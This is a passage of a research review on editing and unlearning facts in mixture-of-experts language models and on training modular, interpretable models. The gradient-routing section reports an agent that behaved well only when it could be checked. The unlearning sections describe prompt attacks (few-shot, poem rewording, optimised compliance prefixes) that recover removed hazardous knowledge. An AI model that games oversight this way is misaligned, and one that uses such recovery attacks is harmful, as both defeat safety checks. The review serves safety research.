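ROME's default layers come from causal tracing, averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the new answer's probability.

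The correlation was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. ROME and MEMIT work well when they edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME achieved, on average, over 96% of the possible increase in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left to explain, and the importance of the layer may mostly reflect failures in the last one. Since ROME can overwrite a fact in almost any tested layer, a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

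Hase and colleagues found the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. Tracing results did correlate with editing success when they changed the task to resemble tracing, by editing the model to recover the right answer from a noised prompt. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Later editing work often chooses the layer in advance. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, skips the tracing and applies ROME at a software library's default layer. Gu and colleagues list tracing as the first step of editing, but they edit layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B for every fact. Lu and colleagues found their expert for factual recall far from those layers, in layer 44, though they patched a later token than the one ROME uses.

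### Dividing an edit among experts

Each expert has its own keys and its own output matrix, and the layer adds up the results using the routing weights. An edit therefore has to find a change $\Delta_n$ for each expert $n$ so that, for every edited fact $i$,

$$\sum_n g_{i,n}\,(W_n+\Delta_n)\,k_{i,n} \approx v_i$$

Suppose two experts run with weights 0.73 and 0.27 and their keys have the same length. The smallest overall update that changes the layer's output by $r$ changes the first expert's output by about $1.20r$ and the second's by $0.45r$. Editing only the second expert would require changing its output by $3.7r$, which would disturb the model's output on other text that uses this expert. An edit also has no effect on a paraphrase that the router sends to other experts.

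Solving for all the experts at once takes a lot of compute. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, so it would require inverting a 98,304 × 98,304 matrix. MoEEdit instead solves for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, so each step inverts only a 768 × 768 matrix. It goes through the active experts four times in random order.

Edits can also cause routing drift because, like ablations, they change the input to later routers. If a router's input changes by $\delta u$, its expert scores change by $E^{\top}\delta u$, where each column of $E$ is the router's direction for one expert.

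### MoEEdit's results

To limit drift, Gu and colleagues prevent each expert's update from using directions that matter for other text, like the row (0, 1.25) in the two-neuron example. They adapted this idea from AlphaEdit, a method for dense models. For each expert, they collect its keys $K_n^0$ on a large sample of text and find the directions in which these keys hardly vary. A matrix $P_n$ projects the update onto those directions:

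$$\Delta_n = \hat{\Delta}_n P_n, \qquad P_n K_n^0 \approx 0$$

The expert's output on the sampled text then stays almost the same, and so does the input to later routers.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B after 1,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 50. Edit success is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generality is the same share for paraphrased prompts, and locality measures whether answers about similar subjects stay the same. Routing similarity, measured in layers 11 to 40, is the number of experts chosen both before and after editing, divided by the number chosen at either point.

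| Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality | Routing similarity on edited facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% | 24% to 30% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 82.4% | 22.8% | 71.5% | 47% to 54% |
| UnKE, adapted from dense models | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% | 44% to 52% |
| MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% | 87% to 90% |

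For a token that uses eight experts, a similarity of 88% means that about seven and a half of them stay the same on average, while 25% means that only about three do.

An edited model may prefer the new answer to the old one but still give a different answer. ZsRE, a question-answering test, is stricter because the new answer must be the model's first choice. On that test, MoEEdit raised accuracy from 41.3% to 84.5% on edited questions and reached 78.0% on rephrased ones. Results also depend on the model. On gpt-oss-20b, MoEEdit's generality on CounterFact was only 44.1%, compared with 58.4% for plain fine-tuning, a gap that Gu and colleagues describe as slight.

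Without the projection, routing similarity was still 73% to 74%, so most of the gap between MoEEdit and plain fine-tuning comes from something else, perhaps the least-squares method's smaller updates. Gu and colleagues don't report whether removing the projection made the edits themselves worse.

The comparison with fine-tuning also does not show that routing drift causes the damage. On ZsRE, plain fine-tuning cut accuracy on unrelated questions from 40.9% to 2.2%. A model that badly damaged would probably choose different experts whatever the cause of the damage.

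### A faster editor

In *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) use an algebraic identity to replace the huge matrix with one that has a row for each edit, so a batch of 50 edits requires inverting only a 50-by-50 matrix. Their method, MoTE, also computes the update only for the last edited layer and applies smaller versions of it to earlier layers.

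Edits made with these shortcuts alone generalised poorly. Maksimov and colleagues reasoned that experts in a layer share structure, which methods that treat them as unrelated blocks don't use. They stack the experts' output matrices into a three-dimensional array, find the main directions along each dimension, and restrict the update to combinations of these directions.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality | Seconds per 1,000 edits |
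| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 477 |
| | Shortcuts only | 94.8% | 69.7% | 83.7% | 82 |
| | MoTE | 97.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 717 |
| | Shortcuts only | 82.3% | 54.4% | 81.3% | 121 |
| | MoTE | 89.2% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 113 |

MoTE is about six times as fast as MoEEdit, although these times exclude the search for the new values, which both methods need. MoTE loses a few points of quality on the older model and ten points of generality on the newer one, which has 256 routed experts per layer. The shared structure improves generality but reduces locality, presumably because it spreads each update over more experts. On gpt-oss-20b, it raised edit success and slightly lowered generality.

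Maksimov and colleagues report generality for MoEEdit on Qwen3-30B-A3B about eight points lower than Gu and colleagues did. They name a later release of the model, which may explain the difference. Their scores for the fine-tuning baselines match the earlier paper's to two decimal places, so Maksimov and colleagues probably copied them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning removes a body of knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, without putting anything in its place. A typical method trains the model to do badly on a forget set and well on a retain set by minimising

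$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

WMDP, a common benchmark, tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions, so the goal is a score near 25% (chance) after unlearning. Researchers use MMLU to check how much general knowledge the model retains.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, applied four standard unlearning methods to two MoE models and two dense ones. The MoE models usually lost more general knowledge and forgot less of the target knowledge. As unlearning went on, the routers sent hazardous text to fewer and fewer of the experts that had originally processed it. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that this shift is a shortcut that improves the forget score but leaves the knowledge in the original experts. Training then damages the replacement experts, which the model needs for other tasks.

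In one test, training only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE lowered its WMDP score from 41.9% to 25.3%. The experts were unchanged, so the knowledge in them must have survived. But the MMLU score also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%, which shows that the new routing had badly damaged the model in general rather than hiding one subject.

Training only the experts did about as much harm. Freezing the routers didn't prevent the shift, because changes to early experts alter the inputs to later routers.

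SEUF trains only the expert with the highest average routing weight on the forget set, along with that expert's part of the router. A penalty encourages the router to keep choosing that expert. Combined with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, SEUF brought Qwen1.5-MoE to 25.4% on WMDP and 53.5% on MMLU. RMU alone gave 26.1% and 35.6%.

Choosing the right expert mattered in that model, since training a random one left the WMDP score at 35.1%. But in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training a random expert gave a slightly lower WMDP score than training the chosen one (27.2% vs. 28.6%), and an MMLU score only 2.4 points lower.

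### Constraining the router

*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces SEUF's penalty with a constraint and trains all the experts. For each piece of retained text, training may not change the router's scores for the experts it originally chose, and may raise other experts' scores only as long as those experts stay unselected. For example, if the lowest-scoring chosen expert had a score of 2.0 and an unchosen expert had 1.4, the unchosen expert's score may rise by just under 0.6. A variant that needs less compute trains without constraints and then adjusts the router to restore its original scores on the retained text.

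They tested both on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scores about 70% on MMLU before unlearning. All rows in the table use RMU. The last column gives the WMDP score when they forced the unlearned model to use the experts the original router had chosen.

| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU | Routing similarity on retained text | WMDP with original experts forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 37% |
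| Frozen router | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | |
| SEUF | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 33% |
| GRIP, during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 27% |
| GRIP, after training | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | |

Here stable routing does go with less damage, and freezing the router's weights is again not enough. Zhu, Wei and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that routing stays the same. They also note that a model trained from the start without the forgotten text might route the retained text differently, so preserving the old routing may not be the ideal target.

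### Can the knowledge be recovered?

Forcing the model to use its original experts raised the score by 11 percentage points without constraints, 8 with SEUF and 3 with GRIP. These differences are approximate because the forced score covers only questions whose routing had changed, while the normal scores match those for the full test. They still suggest that some hazardous knowledge remained in experts the router no longer chose.

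An attacker can recover the hidden knowledge without controlling the router. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues put five example questions in the prompt, the score of the model without constraints rose to 38%. Rewriting the questions as poems raised it to 37%. These prompts recovered as much as forcing the experts did, so rerouting may not be the main way the knowledge stayed hidden. The same prompts raised the score to at most 34% with SEUF, 29% with GRIP and 28% for an unlearned dense model.

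Zhuang and colleagues had found no recovery in a different test. They optimised 400 prompts to make an unlearned DeepSeek-V2-Lite begin its replies with "Sure, here is the answer:", and its score on the forgotten facts stayed at 1%. But making a model agree to answer doesn't necessarily help it answer correctly.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also tested whether training one expert is enough for unlearning. With the router constrained, training only the top expert left 7 points recoverable, compared with 3 when all experts were trained. Without the hard constraint, training all experts barely improved recovery and lowered MMLU from 58% to 47%. Cybersecurity knowledge therefore seems to be spread over several experts, and removing it requires both broad training and stable routing.

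### Protecting the experts that forget

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, identify another cause of damage. During unlearning, the gradient for a single expert is

$$-\,p^{f}\,\bar{g}^{f} + \lambda\, p^{r}\,\bar{g}^{r}$$

where $p^f$ and $p^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert, and $\bar{g}^f$ and $\bar{g}^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. If an expert runs on 40% of the hazardous text but only 2% of the retained text, the push to forget has 20 times the weight of the protection, before $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ enough to protect this expert would hold back the others too much.

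The TRACE method trains only the experts that run unusually often on the forget set. It also gives more weight to retained tokens that use these experts. The table shows results on Qwen1.5-MoE, where WMDP is the average of the cybersecurity and biology scores.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 53.9% | 59.5% |
| Standard method, all weights | 25.6% | 23.0% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% |
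| TRACE, expert selection only | 26.6% | 57.3% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% |

Choosing the experts accounted for most of the benefit, and the extra weighting added less than a point on MMLU. It added two points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The weighting had a larger effect when Xie and colleagues removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. It raised the score for related knowledge that the model should keep from 55.2 with selection alone to 66.0. This was above the original score of 62.5, so the model also learned from the retained text during unlearning.

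The main experiments don't include an attempt to recover the knowledge. Since TRACE leaves most experts unchanged, a test like expert forcing would be especially useful.

### Comparison with dense models

None of these experiments applied the same edits to both an MoE model and a matched dense model. Gu et al. and Maksimov et al. edited only MoE models. The dense results that *GRIP* reports alongside its main scores come from earlier tests of Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B, which differ from Qwen3 in developer and training data.

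Zhuang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, running the same four unlearning methods on MoE and dense models. Their results support the warning that methods developed for dense models can fail on MoE models. But the dense models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, also differed from the MoE models in size and training, so the results don't show how much of the failure comes from having experts.

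The fact-editing scores are similar, but they aren't comparable either. On CounterFact, ROME reached 99% on GPT-J and MoEEdit reached 99.3% on Qwen3. For ROME, Hase and colleagues measured how much each separate edit raised the new answer's probability. For MoEEdit, Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to one model and counted how often the new answer beat the old one.

Precise fact editing is possible in MoE models, but the best editing methods don't rely on experts having understandable roles. They edit layers chosen in advance and divide each change among whichever experts are active. In five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses 40 of the 640 experts, so 1,000 edits probably affect a large share of the 640.

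Unlearning experiments better support the idea that routing helps with editing. Restricting training to the experts most active on hazardous text preserved far more general knowledge than training every weight. Some of this benefit may come from changing fewer weights. A fair comparison with a dense model would train an equally small group of its neurons, those most active on the same text.

Comparing fact editing in matched MoE and dense models would need little new software, because MoEEdit's equations reduce to the dense ones when there is a single expert with a routing weight of 1. The same program could therefore edit both. Researchers could train an MoE and a dense model on the same text, select facts that both reproduce correctly, and adjust the edits until the success rate is the same in both. They could then compare the damage to related facts and other abilities.

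## Models trained to be modular or readable

People who edit or audit a finished model have to work with the way training arranged its knowledge. Some researchers instead train models to keep knowledge separate, by changing how routers choose experts, forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, or controlling which weights learn from which text.

### Expert groups that work alone

Ordinary MoE models spread the tokens in a single passage over most of their experts, so someone who only needs mathematics can't delete most of the experts and still have a working model. This would be possible with a model that used separate experts for each subject.

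Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, added one rule to training: all the tokens in a document must choose their experts from the same pool. For each document, the layer averages the router's probabilities $p_t$ over all $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Each token then picks its top $k$ experts from the pool $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one. Averaged over a whole recipe, the routing probabilities are 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, so the pool consists of the first two experts. The word "the" in that recipe has probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40. Ordinary routing would send it to the fourth expert, along with "the" from every other kind of text. That expert is outside the pool, so the token goes to the second expert instead,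 with a rescaled weight of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The rule requires document boundaries but no topic labels.

With a fixed pool size, the model worked well only when it ran with about that many experts. In a short training run with pools of 32, it scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts per layer but 33.6 with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from the 8 experts a token uses to all 127 routed experts. The scores rose to 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128. The average pool is about 68 experts, so the constraint is loose for many documents.

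The pool rule also conflicts with load balancing over small batches, which spreads the tokens of a few documents across all the experts. Wang and colleagues found that training was unstable with small-batch balancing but stable with the global balancing that Qwen3 uses. Global balancing spreads different documents across different experts, while the pool rule keeps each document's tokens together.

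EMO has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and its main training run used 1 trillion tokens. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. The table gives the scores with all experts available.

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
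| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores below the standard model on four of the five rows, by up to 1.9 points, although the paper describes it as matching the standard model. A second pair of models, trained on 130 billion tokens, shows the same pattern of four small losses and a small gain on MMLU. The pool rule therefore probably reduces capability slightly.

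To build a smaller model for one subject, Wang and colleagues ran a few example questions through EMO, ranked the experts by average routing probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. A single example that included worked demonstrations was enough to choose a good set. EMO lost about 1 point with 25% of the experts and about 3 points with 12.5%, while the standard MoE model lost about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, the 15-point loss left the standard model at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

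Much of this ability can be added late in training. Wang and colleagues took the standard model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and applied the pool rule for a final 50 billion. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8 on MMLU, against 41.4 for EMO and about 32 for the model trained without the rule.

The experts also divide the text differently. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by their routing and had a language model describe the groups. The standard model's groups were mostly word types such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's were subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. Tokens from the same document are expected to group together, because the pool rule makes them share experts. Tokens from separate documents on the same subject also group together, which is more informative because the rule does not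 require it.

All these results measure how well a model performs when only a group of its experts is kept. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could also switch off the experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge, but a model that can handle a subject with only 16 experts may also handle it without those 16. Attention layers and the shared expert process every document, and because pool sizes are random, a document can often train most of the experts in a layer. Small groups of EMO's experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes subjects, and this does point towards real separation between groups. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because it isn't a single subject.

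### Smaller experts and fixed domains

Park, Ahn and colleagues tried to make individual experts meaningful in Monet, a 2025 design with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, which combine to form 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts, so the number of stored weights grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

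Park and colleagues tested knowledge removal by switching off the experts most associated with an academic subject, a programming language or toxic text. They reported that the targeted ability fell while general performance held up. But each half of an expert belongs to 512 experts, so switching off one expert doesn't delete its weights, and someone with a copy of the model could switch it back on.

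MoE-X, which Yang, Venhoff and colleagues also presented in 2025, is designed to make neurons readable. It encourages sparse activation within each expert, and its router favours the experts in which the fewest neurons would be active. Yang and colleagues tested it on chess and on language models that they compared with GPT-2, so there is little evidence about larger models. Wang and colleagues point out that designs like Monet and MoE-X don't ensure that a group of experts can work without the others.

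For FlexOlmo, another 2025 model, developers divide the training data by subject, train an expert on each part, and merge the experts into one model, so each expert's role is known from the start. However, many documents belong to several subjects or none, and Wang and colleagues argue that fixing the subjects in advance limits the whole model's performance and makes it harder to use on new subjects.

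### Models with almost no connections

Even an expert with a clear role has dense weights inside, so its neurons can be as hard to interpret as those of a small dense model. Gao and colleagues address this with weight-sparse transformers. When only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each neuron has few inputs and outputs, so a person can trace its connections.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue Python code. They took a sparse model and a dense model that predict ordinary code equally well. For each model and task, they trained a mask that removes as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller on average in the sparse model.

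The string-closing circuit, with its 12 nodes and 9 connections, shows how readable the result can be. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. The circuit's detector neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and its classifier neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The detector's signal directs the attention head to the opening mark, and the head copies the classifier's signal from there. If the string so far has four tokens, and the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 while the other three get 0, the softmax puts $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98%, of the attention on the opening mark. The head then writes about +0.98 at the end of the string if the classifier's value is +1, which makes a double mark more likely, or about −0.98 if the value is −1, which makes a single mark more likely.

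The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find it without knowing the task. A circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested would be harder to find this way, because its 6 main channels have 283 connections.

The nesting circuit did allow a prediction about the whole model. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would fail on long lists. It did, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

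Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but they have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the efficiency of dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

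### Bridges to a dense model

To avoid this problem, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, a component called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, with some layers dense and the others sparse, and required the mixtures' predictions to stay close to the dense model's.

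A researcher can then find a feature in the readable sparse model and use it to change the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they picked a channel that records the type of quotation mark, worked out how to change it from double to single, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

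These are two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model. As Gao and colleagues note, a bridge is a kind of SAE, so it raises the same doubt about whether a learned dictionary reflects the original model. They suggest bridging a large model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, because copying everything into a sparse model would take too much compute.

### Do the small circuits describe the model?

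A search for the smallest circuit that performs a task might find one that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and looked for such circuits. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed.

Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although nothing in the model's training should have taught it the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. In one circuit for the real task, the attention head attended evenly to all the tokens, whereas in the full model it attended mainly to the name.

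Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The right word depends on the first name, but if the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Drori searched for circuits 100 times using only sentences whose names differed in gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have relied mostly on the first name, but many of the circuits were wrong almost every time.

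Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori's search also set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which gives larger circuits and may be more faithful. Still, the 16-fold difference depends on the same kind of search and should be checked with a stricter one, such as one that removes random or deliberately damaging combinations of the unneeded parts, as the later versions of parameter decomposition do. The correct prediction about long lists is better evidence than circuit size, because it concerned the full model on inputs outside the original task.

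### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined one weight at a time without the search, over all kinds of text that the model was trained on. They set each weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

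To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight remains only where rule $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where the rule applies. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight counted as interpretable if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the tokens. The "import" rule scored 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

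| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. The rates also depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, although the four models ranked in the same order whichever rule writer was used.

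Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and training text. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so only about 20 in every 1,000 need explaining, and the method reliably explains 2 of them. In the dense model, all 1,000 need explaining, and the method explains 15. Sparse training produced fewer readable weights in total, but it left only about 18 per 1,000 unexplained, compared with 985 in the dense model.

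The rules specify when a weight matters, but not what it does. Most are just lists of tokens. In one neuron that responds to numbers, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. They also note that their rules can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights may have a clear role that the method misses.

### Choosing where knowledge goes

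Neither weight sparsity nor EMO's pools let a developer decide in advance where a particular subject will go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text. For a layer's activations $a$ and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, the layer passes on

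$$x = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The stop function leaves the value unchanged but prevents the gradient from flowing back through it, so the whole network still helps to predict the text, but only the chosen part learns from it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mention forests, trees or woodland. They routed learning from those stories to extra neurons, which they deleted after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed knowledge of forests better than data filtering, or training a model from scratch without the labelled stories, because the filtered model still learned about forests from the unlabelled ones.

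Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. The extra neurons learn about forests from labelled stories. When an unlabelled forest story appears in training, those neurons already help to predict it, so the remaining error is small and the rest of the network has less to learn. This requires the extra neurons to run on unlabelled text too. An older design that kept each module separate did not show the effect.

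In the early version, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a transformer with 700 million parameters. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, which should have been unaffected. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology documents, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the loss calculation hardly changed the virology figure, so the neurons had held information about more than those words.

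Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and they wanted it to go only to the diamond. They could check which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could detect which episodes those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could check and to approach it when they couldn't. With gradient routing, each checked episode trained one of two experts, depending on whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost. With checks on 5% of the squares, running only the diamond expert worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many checks.

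### Removing biology from a small model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method by blocking changes to the weights themselves. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Biology articles could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model normally.

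Deleting the reserved weights left the model worse at predicting biology text than two models trained on filtered data. One had trained without biology articles, and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. This is plausible because articles on other subjects contain some biology, and absorption would send part of it to the reserved weights. The drawback was a slightly higher loss on general text, equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less compute.

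The biology knowledge also returned slowly. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a half-biology mixture until the model predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one.

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
| --- | --- |
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
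| Reserved weights | 92 million |

A separate test with English and Spanish stories measured how much the rest of the network learned from unlabelled Spanish text. In one case, 144 million unlabelled tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, about 0.7% as many. With filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are all tiny.

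### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took gradient routing up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every feed-forward layer for each sensitive subject. A conference abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls it a gradient-routed mixture of experts, but it has no learned router. During training, the label on the text decides which module runs. Afterwards, the developer decides:

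$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the main feed-forward network, which always runs, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is switched on and 0 otherwise. A company could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Virology text always trained the virology module and trained the main network about half the time. On general text, a random module sometimes also ran, so that the main network would work with or without it.

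Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. When the module for one topic was off, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Removing a topic therefore lowers the score to about that level rather than to zero, because most of the performance comes from general knowledge of language and stories.

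With the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM again came close to filtering. It needed one training run, while filtering needed five to produce the same five combinations of subjects. But a simpler method did equally well. Roland and colleagues trained one model without the sensitive text, then fitted a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for each subject. Gradient routing may therefore be unnecessary when every document has a correct label.

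When half of the labels were missing, GRAM did better than filtering and adapters. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, and the other two methods both scored 0.85. GRAM also worked with several modules switched on together, while combining adapters reduced performance. But the missing labels were chosen at random, and a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document, perhaps those that look least like virology. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

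In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap in scores between retained and removed subjects widened with size. This trend is weaker evidence about much larger models because each size from 2 billion parameters up had only one run, and the score on retained virology at 5 billion was unexpectedly high, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their settings. Another weakness is that the scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out, and a model's danger depends on its absolute ability.

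### Cost, scale and evidence

| | EMO | Weight-sparse transformers | GRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest scale | 14 billion parameters, 1 billion active | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 5 billion parameters |
| Main cost | Up to 1.9 points on standard tests | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Up to 10% more active feed-forward weights |
| Labels needed in training | None | None | Subject labels on at least part of the text |
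| Main evidence of separation | A few experts can handle one subject | Small circuits that the task depends on | Removed subjects stay weak after brief retraining |

GRAM has the best evidence that knowledge was removed, because the researchers tried to recover it. But they gave the attacker only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that a larger effort would recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could supply the missing information in the prompt.

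With gradient routing, an auditor knows which subject a module was meant to hold, but the module's weights are no easier to read. A weight-sparse circuit, by contrast, shows the steps of a computation. Gradient routing also works only for subjects that developers think of before training and can recognise in text. Closely related subjects may be impossible to separate by any of these methods, since much of what a model needs to know about vaccines also applies to dangerous viruses.

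Gao and colleagues want to combine the approaches in weight-sparse MoE models, because experts might reduce the compute needed for sparse training and let a model keep more weights without becoming harder to interpret. These are still research models. Roland and colleagues don't know whether GRAM's separation would last through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, hasn't used it in any production model and isn't sure it will.
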